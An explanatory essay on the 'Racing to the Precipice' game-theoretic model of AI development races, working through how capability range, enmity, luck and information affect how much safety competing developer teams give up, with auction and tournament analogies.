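# Capability, luck and safety in the "Racing to the Precipice" model of AI development

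## The race model and what "importance of capability" means in it

In an AI race, several developers compete to be the first to build a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Precautions against accidents take time and money, so a developer can go faster by taking fewer of them. If coming first is worth enough, every developer has a reason to do this, and the first AI built may be more dangerous than any of them wanted.

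Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this worry into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. They asked how much safety each team gives up when every team looks after its own interests, and which features of a race make a disaster more or less likely. Researchers still build on the model. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call it foundational in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which uses game theory to study when states would choose to halt work on superintelligence.

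One result of "Racing to the Precipice" is that disaster becomes less likely as capability matters more relative to risk-taking. Readers could easily mistake this for a claim about capability relative to luck, which would apply to a different kind of race.

### The rules

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability, c, which is how well it would do in the race if it took no safety precautions. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to study a pledge by AI firms to give away much of any enormous future profit. It interprets capability as how quickly a firm could develop the AI if it ignored safety, given its talent, money and other resources.

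The safety level is also the probability that a team's AI, if that team wins, causes no disaster. At s = 1 a disaster is impossible and at s = 0 it is certain. If safety had no effect on disaster, no team would take precautions, since they would only reduce its chance of winning. A team skimps when it chooses a safety level below 1 to gain ground. Only the winner's safety level sets the probability of disaster, because the losers, who may have skimped more, never finish their AI.

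A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A disaster gives every team 0. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. In an example from Bova and colleagues, a team with an enmity of 0.4 finds a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster, so it gets 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory. As Bova and colleagues point out, the mathematics only requires that a disaster leave every team with a payoff of zero, so it need not be human extinction.

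Victory is safe with probability s, so the winner's expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e)s, where s is the winner's value.

In this example, team A has capability 1.2 and team B has capability 0.9. Each knows the other's capability, enmity is 0.5, and a tie goes to A. In the table, both teams start fully safe and then respond to each other.

| Safety levels (A, B) | Scores (A, B) | Winner | Chance of disaster | Expected payoffs (A, B) |
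|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.2, −0.1 | A | 0% | 1, 0.5 |
| 1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.3 | B | 40% | 0.3, 0.6 |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3 | A | 20% | 0.8, 0.4 |
| 0.8, 0.45 | 0.4, 0.45 | B | 55% | 0.225, 0.45 |
| 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6 | A, on the tie | 40% | 0.6, 0.3 |

At the start B is going to lose and can expect 0.5. By cutting its safety level to 0.6 it overtakes A and can expect 0.6, so it cuts. A then does better by cutting too, and the teams keep undercutting each other until the last row. There, B would have to go below a safety level of 0.3 to overtake A, and winning would then be worth less than the 0.3 that B gets by losing. If A became any more careful, B would win with a very unsafe AI.

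A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each team, from which no team can gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. The last row is an equilibrium, and both teams are worse off in it than in the first row.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach such a point much as A and B do, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. They calculate the equilibrium directly, without modelling that process.

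All of this depends on the minus sign in c − s, which means that safety precautions set a team back. *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes a comment by Miles Brundage that questions this assumption. Safety work might improve a team's position if customers reward careful firms, or if useful AI has to work closely with people for long periods. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and more useful for testing assumptions and prompting richer models. The objection is fair, and it limits the model to precautions that do set a team back. Precautions that improve a team's position need no analysis of this kind, because a selfish team would take them anyway.

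### What μ measures

So far we have taken the capabilities of A and B as given. In the model, each team's capability is drawn at random, independently of the others, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. μ is called the capability range. Armstrong and colleagues describe capability as the dominant factor when μ is high, with teams gaining very little by skimping on safety. When μ is low, taking more risk can make a team much more likely to win.

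The reason is a matter of units. Safety always runs from 0 to 1, so a team that abandons every precaution always gains exactly one point of score. Whether one point is a lot depends on how far apart the teams are. Dividing every score by μ makes this visible, and it changes nothing about who wins:

(c − s)/μ = c/μ − s/μ

The first term, c/μ, is now a rank between 0 and 1. A team with rank 0.6 is more capable than 60% of possible teams. The second term is the score a team gives up for safety, in the same units. Skipping all precautions therefore adds 1/μ of the range of capability to a team's score. At μ = 10 this is a tenth of the range, enough to lift a team from the middle of the field to the 60th percentile. At μ = 1 it is the entire range, so the weakest possible team with no precautions ties with the strongest possible team at full safety. At μ = 0.5 it is twice the range, and differences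 in capability hardly matter.

Suppose A and B came from a range of μ = 2, so their ranks are 0.6 and 0.45. We can hold those ranks fixed, along with enmity at 0.5, and change only μ. At μ = 4 the capabilities become 2.4 and 1.8. A scores 1.4 at full safety, and B can overtake it only with a safety level below 0.4. Winning that way is worth less to B than the 0.5 it gets if A wins safely, so B keeps its full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. At μ = 1 the capabilities are 0.6 and 0.45, the teams undercut each other on safety until A's level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Since the ranks are the same in all these races, the difference in risk comes from how much safety counts relative to capability.

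μ therefore matters because it sets how widely the teams' capabilities vary, not because it sets how able they are overall. Adding the same amount to every team's capability would leave the gaps between scores unchanged, and the race would go exactly as before. The average gap in capability between two teams is a third of μ, so at μ = 3 a typical lead equals the most a rival could gain by dropping its precautions.

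Bova and colleagues interpret μ more practically, as the average difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. On this reading, μ can rise because safety gets easier. This is consistent with the algebra, in which halving how far full safety sets a team back has the same effect as doubling μ. A harder technology, however, raises μ only if it also widens the gaps in capability between teams. In the model it always does, because the average capability and the spread are both proportional to μ, but a real technology could become harder for every team equally.

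### The finding and the advice

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what teams know. With no information, a team knows nobody's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with public information, each team knows everyone's. For each case they calculate the disaster risk, the probability that the winning team's AI causes a disaster, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

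In all three cases the disaster risk falls as μ rises. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. The formulas differ, but Armstrong and colleagues offer the same intuition for each case, which is that a team is less inclined to skimp on precautions if skimping gains it only a small advantage.

The result sounds almost obvious after the rescaling, because the same change in μ that makes capability matter more also means that a team gains less by skimping on safety. The model also measures how fast the risk falls and shows that the teams' reactions to one another never reverse the effect.

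Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about the importance of capability directly, since the technology largely determines it. They suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little return. This follows from the finding if the model is roughly right. The advice concerns how much a team gains by taking risks, and it gives no reason to prefer a race that the ablest team reliably wins. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), is more guarded than the report, adding a final sentence to the abstract that makes the practical lessons depend on the results persisting in more realistic models.

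### Capability against luck

The wording of "Racing to the Precipice" encourages the confusion with luck. Its abstract warns of races in which risk-taking is "more important than skill", and in ordinary speech the opposite of skill is chance. Bostrom's book adds to the confusion by describing a team's capability as "measuring its raw ability and luck", in a passage that *Superintelligence 28* quotes.

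Capability can include luck. A team that stumbled on a good idea last year is now more capable, and if it knows this, it can take it into account when it chooses a safety level. In the 2013 model, luck after that choice has no effect on who wins. Once the capabilities are drawn and the safety levels chosen, the team with the highest score is certain to win, even if it leads by a thousandth of a point.

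To put chance back in, economists use a contest success function, a rule that turns the competitors' performances into their chances of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, had battles, lawsuits and election campaigns in mind as well as lobbying. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added such a function to the race model. With two teams whose scores are k₁ and k₂, the first team wins with probability

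e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where the e is the base of natural logarithms and has nothing to do with enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race: how strongly an advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. When A and B are both fully safe, A leads by 0.3. At m = 0 that lead is worthless and the race is a coin toss. A wins 57% of the time at m = 1, 82% at m = 5 and 99.8% at m = 20. As m grows without limit the better performer always wins, and this limiting case is the original model.

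Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when builders must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. They also distinguish luck from ignorance, since a team may know precisely how good it is and still face a race that chance will largely decide. A team with no information, by contrast, does not know whether its resources help at all.

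The two parameters enter the odds in different places. The logarithm of A's odds of beating B is

m·μ·(difference in rank) − m·(difference in safety level)

Decisiveness, m, multiplies both terms, so a higher m makes both ability and skimping on safety matter more relative to luck. The capability range multiplies only the ability term, so a wider range makes ability matter more relative to skimping. A statement such as "capability matters more in this race" could therefore mean either a higher m or a wider capability range.

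Either m or μ can be high while the other is low. When teams are scaling up a familiar design and testing takes up most of the schedule, the team that is ahead when the race is decided will almost certainly win, so m is high. But any team can gain a lot of ground by dropping the tests, so μ is low. When teams are searching for an unknown idea and their precautions barely slow them down, m is low and μ is high.

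The notation is also confusing. *Contest Functions*, a survey of these rules by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, uses μ for decisiveness, so a higher μ there means less luck, while in the race model it means a smaller return to skimping. Roussel and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate symbols for the capability gap between two states and the uncertainty about the outcome, so they can vary one while holding the other fixed.

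## When no team knows its capability

Armstrong and colleagues start with the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on what real competitors know, since a developer usually has some idea of how to build what it is trying to build. This case is the easiest to solve. Every team faces the same decision with the same information, so it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which all n teams choose the same safety level, s.

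### How far each team skimps

If all n teams have the same safety level, s, the most capable team wins, and each team has a 1/n chance of being that team. Suppose one team cuts its safety level by a small amount, d, while the others stay at s.

The cut adds d to the team's score. This changes the winner only if the team would otherwise have finished behind its strongest rival by less than d. Wherever that rival's capability happens to lie, the team's own capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width μ. The chance that it falls in the strip of width d just below the rival is therefore d/μ. (A rival very close to the bottom of the range leaves less room for the strip, but this correction vanishes as d shrinks.)

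If the cut changes the winner, the team gets about s from winning instead of (1 − e)s from losing, a gain of s·e. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore (d/μ)·s·e.

The cost arises when the team would have won anyway. Its victory is now less likely to be safe, by d, and it had a 1/n chance of winning, so the expected cost is d/n. In equilibrium the benefit and the cost of a small cut are equal:

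s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

The disaster risk is 1 − μ/(en) when μ is less than en. When μ is at least en, the teams choose full safety and the risk is zero.

The benefit of skimping on safety depends on the safety level, s. As the teams become less safe, winning is worth less because the winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster. This stops the teams from cutting safety all the way to zero.

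With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5 and a disaster risk of 50%. The table shows what one team can expect if it chooses a different safety level while its rival stays at 0.5.

| Own safety level | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 32% | 0.224 |
| 0.6 | 40.5% | 0.243 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.238 |
| 0.3 | 68% | 0.204 |

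If both teams kept full safety, each could expect a payoff of 0.5, twice as much. But if one team then cut its safety level to 0.9, it would win 59.5% of the time and expect 0.536, so full safety does not last.

At μ = 2, full safety does last. Cutting safety to 0.9 now raises a team's chance of winning only to about 55%, and its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.494. With every team at full safety, the disaster risk is zero.

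Five teams at μ = 1 choose a safety level of 0.2, which gives a disaster risk of 80%. They would need a μ of 5 to be fully safe. A small safety cut of d raises a team's chance of winning by d/μ, however many teams there are. But with more teams, the cut adds less to the risk that team faces, because its safety level matters only if it wins, which happens one time in five here.

### An unknown capability works like luck

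The most capable team always wins this race, so an observer who could see every team's capability would know the winner in advance. The teams don't know even their own capabilities, so to them the outcome is a matter of luck, and each of the n teams can only put its chance of winning at 1/n.

A standard economic model of this situation comes from *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981). Lazear and Rosen wanted to explain why firms pay some employees by rank, so that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of a promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. In their model, two workers compete for a fixed prize. Each worker's output is their investment in skill plus a random term, and the worker with the higher output wins. The random term can be ordinary luck, but Lazear and Rosen say it can also be an ability that is revealed only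 slowly over a career. Both affect the worker's decision about how much to invest in the same way, because the worker knows neither when making it.

Two identical workers invest the same amount, so the random terms alone decide who wins. The workers invest all the same, because either would fall behind by stopping. How much they invest depends on a quantity that we can call g, the rate at which a small gain in performance raises the chance of winning:

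marginal cost of investment = (winner's prize − loser's prize) × g

The condition for the race has the same form. The prize for winning is s·e, the marginal loss from skimping on safety is 1/n, and g is 1/μ when capabilities are spread evenly over a range of width μ.

The race differs from a contest between workers in two ways. Workers give up what they invest whether they win or lose, while a team's own skimping on safety hurts it only if it wins, which is why the loss from skimping in the race is 1/n. An employer also fixes the workers' prize in advance, whereas the prize in the race shrinks as the teams become less safe.

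A larger μ makes near-ties rarer. Two teams have capabilities within 0.1 of each other 19% of the time at μ = 1 and about 10% of the time at μ = 2, so skimping on safety changes the winner less often. But no team can see or control its capability, so to them a larger μ means that more of the outcome depends on chance, and they behave exactly as they would if luck mattered more. Emery-Xu and colleagues add real luck to the calculation and find that both kinds of uncertainty raise the safety level. The no-information result is therefore not evidence that a race is safer when ability reliably decides the winner.

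As before, only the gaps in capability between teams matter, so uncertainty that all the teams share has no effect. Similarly, Lazear and Rosen point out that a random factor that affects two workers equally, such as a bad year for the firm, cancels out when the firm compares them.

This matters for how well the model fits the AI research of 2013, which Armstrong and colleagues had in mind. If AI turns out to be harder than expected for everyone, the gaps between teams need not change, so uncertainty about its difficulty gives no team a reason to be careful. Uncertainty about whose approach will work does give them a reason, if the teams are trying different approaches. Teams that all use the same approach with similar resources may be very unsure how well it will work and still expect a close finish.

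### Other distributions of capability

So far every capability between 0 and μ has been equally likely. For other distributions, the balance of benefit and cost gives

s = 1/(e·n·g)

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, g is the integral of the squared density, ∫f(c)² dc, where f(c) is the probability density of capability. The square appears because a tie at c requires both teams to be there. With more teams, a small gain matters only if a team is tied with its strongest rival, so g also depends on where the strongest rival is likely to be:

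g = (n − 1)∫F(c)ⁿ⁻² f(c)² dc

where F(c) is the chance that a team's capability is below c.

*Equilibrium with product differentiation* (Perloff and Salop, 1984) derives the same formula for firms selling competing brands. In its model, each customer buys the brand whose value to them most exceeds its price. A firm that raises its price loses customers, just as a team that raises its safety level becomes less likely to win the race, and the firm collects its price only from the customers it wins. At an enmity of 1, a team's safety level corresponds to the price charged by a firm with no production costs, and the team's capability corresponds to the brand's value to a customer.

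Perloff and Salop prove that if all differences in taste grow in the same proportion, the firms' markup grows in that proportion too. In the race, this means that doubling every gap in capability doubles the safety level until it reaches 1. The finding about μ therefore does not depend on the uniform distribution, as long as widening the range stretches the distribution without changing its shape.

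When there are only two teams, the shape of the distribution makes little difference among ordinary distributions. A bell curve with the same standard deviation as the uniform distribution from 0 to 1 gives a safety level of 0.51 instead of 0.5. But Perloff and Salop also report that an increase in spread that keeps the average and changes the shape can move prices either way.

*How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows that a wider distribution of luck lowers effort if the gap between any two of its percentiles, say the 40th and the 60th, is at least as large as in the narrower distribution, and larger for some pairs. This holds for any number of players and any set of prizes, and no weaker condition guarantees it. A larger variance is not enough, though economists had usually assumed it was. The players are evenly matched, as the teams here are as far as they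 know, so luck that is more dispersed in this sense should also lead the teams to skimp less on safety.

Stretching a distribution always satisfies the condition. Two different distributions over the same interval never do, and there the variance can mislead. Drugov and Ryvkin give the example of a triangular distribution, with most players near the middle, and a V-shaped one, with most players near one end or the other. The V has three times the variance. Applying both to the race, with capabilities from 0 to 2 and an enmity of 1, gives these disaster risks:

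| Distribution from 0 to 2 | Standard deviation | Two teams | Three teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.58 | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Triangular | 0.41 | 25% | 50% | 59% |
| V-shaped | 0.71 | 25% | 50% | 65% |

With two teams, the triangular and V-shaped distributions are equally dangerous. Swapping the triangle's two halves produces the V and doesn't change ∫f², which measures crowding regardless of where it occurs. The uniform distribution is the least crowded on a fixed interval, and two teams with capabilities drawn from it are fully safe.

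With four teams, the location starts to matter because the strongest of a team's three rivals is probably near the top of the range, where the V puts many teams and the triangle very few. A team drawn from the V is more often nearly tied with its strongest rival, so it skimps more on safety, even though the V spreads capabilities out more overall.

### More teams are not always worse

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that without information, adding teams always increases the danger. That conclusion does depend on the shape of the distribution.

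Each extra team makes it less likely that a given team wins, so that team has less to lose by skimping on safety. An extra team can also change g. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) describes g as the chance that a little more effort is decisive, meaning that the player's luck exactly matches the best luck among the rivals. With a uniform distribution, this chance is the same for any number of players, so only the first effect remains, and a hundred times as many teams means a hundredth of the safety. Most distributions thin out towards the top, so the strongest of many rivals is in a sparse region where near-ties are rare.

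How far this offsets the lower cost depends on how quickly the distribution thins out. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) finds that, for a bell curve, going from 10 to 1,000 firms only halves the markup, and the same would hold for the safety level. For an exponential distribution, the two effects cancel. Perloff and Salop show that the price then does not depend on the number of firms, so fifty teams would choose the same safety level as two.

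The effect reverses when the capability distribution has a heavier tail. Ryvkin and Drugov find that total effort can then fall as players join. For example, suppose the minimum capability is 1 and the chance of exceeding any higher value c is 1/c². At an enmity of 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.625 when there are two of them and 0.90 when there are five, so the three extra teams reduce the disaster risk from 37.5% to about 10%. A team needs exceptional capability to beat four others, and a team that capable is usually so far ahead that skimping on safety would not have changed the result.

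Nobody has measured the distribution of capability among AI developers, and the teams' choices depend on the distribution they believe in. Heavy tails are at least plausible for early research. Ryvkin and Drugov note that innovation often consists of a rare breakthrough among many failed attempts, which produces heavy tails in the value of inventions. Heavy tails would be less plausible for ten teams scaling up the same method.

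### A case with no stable safety level

The formula for s comes from checking whether a team would gain by a small change, so it does not rule out that a team would gain by a large one.

In a hypothetical example, two teams each choose at random between two ways to build a technology, one of which will turn out to be much better. A team's capability is between 0.9 and 1 on the better path and between 0 and 0.1 on the worse one. Enmity is 1. The probability density of capability is 5 across these two ranges, which have a total length of 0.2, so g = 25 × 0.2 = 5, and the formula gives a safety level of 1/(2 × 5) = 0.1. Each team wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.05.

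A team would do far better by raising its safety level to 0.9. It would then lose whenever both teams were on the same path, but it would still win whenever it was on the better path and its rival was not. That happens a quarter of the time, so the team would get 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 on average, more than four times what it would get at the formula's safety level.

Full safety is not stable either. If both teams are at 1, each expects 0.5. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 wins whenever both are on the same path, and expects 0.675. Its rival then has a reason to undercut it. When one team has fallen to about 0.4, the other can expect at most 0.24 from cutting further, but 0.25 from going back to full safety and hoping to be alone on the better path. The undercutting then starts again, so there is no safety level that both teams would keep to.

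The average gap between these teams is 0.47, compared with 0.33 for two teams drawn evenly from 0 to 1, who settle at a safety level of 0.5. So a large average gap is not enough for a stable race. The average here combines two very different situations. Sometimes the gap is so wide that safety precautions do not reduce a team's chance of winning, and sometimes it is so narrow that even the smallest cut in safety can decide the race. The teams do not know which situation they are in.

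The same problem arises in the economic models. Perloff and Salop find that there may be no single stable price if many customers have identical tastes, because the smallest price cut then wins all of them. *Aggregation and Imperfect Competition* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) later gave general conditions under which stable prices exist for any number of firms. In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers have no stable level of investment if chance plays too small a part.

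A stable safety level does not always require that much chance. When two teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the safety level in the formula is stable however small μ becomes, although a smaller μ makes the race more dangerous. When capabilities fall into two clusters, stability can depend on their scale. If the two paths led to capabilities of 0 to 1 and 9 to 10, ranges ten times as wide as before, both teams would choose full safety and neither would gain by cutting it. A team would now have to drop all its precautions to win every race against a team on the same path. Neither team could gain by becoming much more careful, as a team could in the narrower race, because both would already be at maximum safety.

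## When teams know their own or each other's capability

Real developers know something about their own capability from their test results, their budgets and what has worked before. Sometimes they know as much about their rivals. Armstrong and colleagues therefore solve the model for two more cases, first where each team knows only its own capability and then where each team knows everyone's.

### Knowing only one's own capability

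With private information, a team can choose its safety level based on its own capability, x, but has to guess its rivals' capabilities. An equilibrium is now a rule, s(x), that sets a safety level for every capability, where no team gains by breaking the rule if the others follow it.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team ends up with a higher score. They point out that otherwise teams would do better by destroying some of their own capability. The most capable team therefore always wins. A team with capability x beats any one rival with probability x/μ, and all n − 1 rivals with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

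As in the case with no information, the rule comes from balancing the cost and benefit of a small safety cut, d. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway:

cost = d·(x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹

The benefit depends on how many rivals have scores just above the team's own. Capabilities are evenly spread, but scores are closer together, because stronger teams use part of their advantage to be safer. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the score rises at the rate 1 − s′. A cut of d therefore takes the team past every rival whose capability is up to d/(1 − s′) above its own. The strongest rival is in that strip with probability (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/μⁿ⁻¹ times the strip's width. Overtaking such a rival is worth s·e, because two teams with nearly the same capability have nearly the same safety level. So

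benefit = d·s·e·(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′)μⁿ⁻¹)

When we set the two equal, μ cancels:

e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′)

A safety level proportional to capability solves this. If s = kx, then s′ = k and the equation becomes e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, so

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Teams with a capability of en − e + 1 or more take full precautions.

Teams A and B from the earlier example have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5, so each divides its capability by 1.5 to set its safety level. A chooses 0.8 and B chooses 0.6. A wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 20%. B could have won with a safety level just under 0.5, which would have raised its expected payoff from 0.4 to just under 0.5, but B doesn't know how close A is.

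### The race as an auction

At an enmity of 1, this race is equivalent to a first-price sealed-bid auction, in which every bidder submits one secret bid and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. A bidder that values the item at x and bids b makes a profit of x − b if it wins and nothing if it loses.

In the race, a team's safety level is its capability minus its score. The team gets that much if it wins and nothing if it loses, since at this enmity a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Capability therefore corresponds to the bidder's value, the score to the bid, and the safety level to the profit. The match depends on skimping on safety hurting a team only if it wins, just as a bidder in this kind of auction pays only if it wins.

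When n bidders have values spread evenly upwards from zero, each bids (n − 1)/n of its value and keeps 1/n as profit. The rule for the race matches this at e = 1, where it becomes s = x/n. We can check the rule for a team with capability 1.2 and one rival who follows it, at μ = 2. If the team chooses safety level s, it wins with probability 1.2 − s, so its expected payoff is s(1.2 − s). This is 0.36 at the rule's safety level of 0.6, and 0.35 at either 0.5 or 0.7.

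A bidder who offers an item's full value at auction can win but gains nothing. Likewise, a team that drops all its precautions can win the race but gains nothing, because its victory is certain to be a disaster. Unlike a bidder's profit, which has no upper limit, a safety level cannot exceed 1, and this difference will matter later.

At lower enmities, each losing bidder in effect receives a fraction 1 − e of the winner's profit. This makes losing less bad, so everyone bids less aggressively and safety levels are higher.

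### When every capability is public

With public information, the outcome depends on the lead, Δ. Suppose the leader has safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead Δ is at least e. Teams further back would have to cut safety even more to win, so they have no effect.

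A leads B by 0.3, which gives A a safety level of 0.6. This is the equilibrium the two teams reached earlier by undercutting each other, and its disaster risk of 40% is twice what it was when each team knew only its own capability. Knowing each other's capability would instead make the race safer if B's capability were 0.3 rather than 0.9. A would then lead by 0.9 and be fully safe, whereas with private information it would still choose a safety level of 0.8.

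When enmity is below 1, there are other equilibria besides Δ/e. The runner-up is going to lose, so its safety level doesn't affect its payoff, and it might as well choose a very low one. If B drops all its precautions, A has to lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead. B then cannot lower its safety any further, and A cannot be more careful without losing. Neither team gains by changing its choice, so this too is a Nash equilibrium, with a disaster risk of 70%. There is an equilibrium for every safety level of A's between Δ and Δ/e, here 0.3 and 0.6. At an enmity of 1, Δ and Δ/e are equal, so there is only one equilibrium.

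Armstrong and colleagues use the safest of these equilibria without discussing the rest, but there are good reasons for their choice. Both teams prefer it because their payoffs, s and (1 − e)s, rise with the leader's safety level. B's recklessness in the other equilibria is also unwise. If A were slightly more careful than expected, B would win with an AI certain to cause a disaster, when losing would have given B a payoff of at least 0.15.

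Emery-Xu and colleagues give a further reason. They prove that when luck plays any part in who wins a two-team race, there is exactly one equilibrium in which the teams do not randomise. As luck shrinks towards zero, the leader's safety level there approaches Δ/e, and the runner-up's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e. Even a little luck gives the runner-up a chance of winning, so it has to care how safe its AI is. Since no real race is entirely free of luck, the reckless equilibria are probably a quirk of the simplified model.

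This formula divides the lead by enmity, so anything that makes losing less bad makes the leader safer. The profit-sharing pledge that Bova and colleagues study does this. Suppose A and B both promise to give half the winner's profits to good causes, and each finds a donation to those causes 20% as bad as a disaster. Under their formula, the promise lowers the effective enmity from 0.5 to about 0.28, which is less than A's lead, so A takes full precautions. A's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and B's from 0.3 to 0.65. Bova and colleagues find that firms that already know each other's capabilities are often willing to join a wider range of such pledges than firms that do not.

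### The disaster risk in each case

With private information, averaging over the capability of the best team gives a disaster risk of

- 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1
- (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) if μ is at least that

The first line contains the product of n and μ, and the second contains a power. Armstrong and colleagues print the product as "µn", which is easy to misread as a power.

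With public information the average runs over the lead:

- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e
- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ is at least e

For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas give these risks:

| Capability range (μ) | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 8% | 23% |

The agreement at μ = 1 is an instance of revenue equivalence, a theorem about auctions. If two kinds of auction both give the item to the bidder who values it most, and a bidder with the lowest possible value makes no profit on average in either, then under standard conditions the seller's average revenue is the same in both, and so is the bidders' average profit.

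At an enmity of 1, the race with public information ends like a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders in such an auction do best by bidding their true values, so the winner pays the runner-up's value and keeps the difference between that and its own. In the race, the leader's score falls to the runner-up's capability, and the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability.

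A team that knows only its own capability doesn't know its lead, but it can calculate what its lead would be on average if it won. With two teams, a winner with capability 0.8 has beaten a rival with capability between 0 and 0.8, so its average lead is 0.4. The private rule, x/2, also gives a safety level of 0.4. With public information, the same winner would choose a safety level between 0 and 0.8, depending on the rival's capability, and the average would again be 0.4.

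This no longer holds when leads can exceed 1, because safety is capped at 1. For example, a winner with capability 3 at μ = 4 has a lead between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5. It is always fully safe with private information, but with public information it is less than fully safe in the third of races where its lead is below 1. Its safety level averages one half in those races, so its overall risk is 17%. A lead of 3 makes it no safer than a lead of 1, so the easy races cannot make up for the close ones. With private information, the team cannot tell these races apart, so it chooses one safety level for all of them, and its wide leads make up for its narrow ones.

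Private information is therefore never the more dangerous of the two at an enmity of 1. At lower enmities it can be. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, two teams face a risk of 78% with private information and 67% with public. The order switches at a μ of about 1.67, and at μ = 4 the risks are 5% and 12%. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print a condition that would put the switch at 2.42. It contains a cube where the 2013 formulas give a square, apparently a misprint.)

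Private information can create a high risk of disaster even when enmity is very low, meaning the teams hardly mind who wins. Suppose enmity is 0.01, μ is 1 and both teams intend to be fully safe. A team with almost no capability can beat only a rival that is weaker still. It is unlikely to win, so it has little to lose from a small cut in safety, and even a slight gain makes the cut worthwhile. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut safety to stay ahead of teams like that, and the cutting spreads up through the whole range of possible capabilities. The resulting disaster risk is 34%. With public information it is about 1%, because the weaker team can see that it is behind and cares too little about losing to cut safety to catch up.

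### Do teams skimp less as μ rises?

In both sets of formulas, the disaster risk falls as μ rises. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to teams having less reason to skimp on safety when skimping gains them little. That explanation fits teams with no information well, since μ is all they have to go on. It needs qualifying here, because μ appears in neither x/(en − e + 1) nor Δ/e.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and private information, a team with capability 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6 whether μ is 2 or 4. A wider range of capabilities makes near-ties rarer, which reduces the benefit of cutting safety. But it also adds stronger potential rivals, so the team is less likely to win, which reduces the expected harm from cutting safety in the same proportion. The team can beat only weaker rivals, whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.2 whatever μ is. With public information,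 the teams know the lead, so the range it came from is irrelevant.

A rise in μ lowers the risk by making strong winners and large leads more common. It does not change what a team does at a given capability or lead. When μ rises from 1 to 2, the winner's average capability doubles from 0.67 to 1.33, and the average lead doubles from 0.33 to 0.67.

The explanation works better if we follow a team's rank instead of its capability. A team that is more capable than 60% of possible teams has a capability of 1.2 at μ = 2 and 2.4 at μ = 4. Its safety level rises from 0.6 to 1, and teams at every other rank also become safer, unless they were already fully safe.

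The right comparison depends on why μ has risen. If new and stronger competitors become possible, an existing developer whose own capability is unchanged has no reason to become more careful. If full safety now sets every team back less, the existing developers keep their ranks and do become more careful. Steering research towards approaches that reward risk-taking less, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest, is a change of the second kind, so it should affect how the present teams behave as well as which sort of team is likely to win.

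### Weak winners and close rivals

In the table, the risk also falls much faster when information is private. Raising μ from 2 to 4 divides the risk by four with private information, but cuts it by a little less than half with public information.

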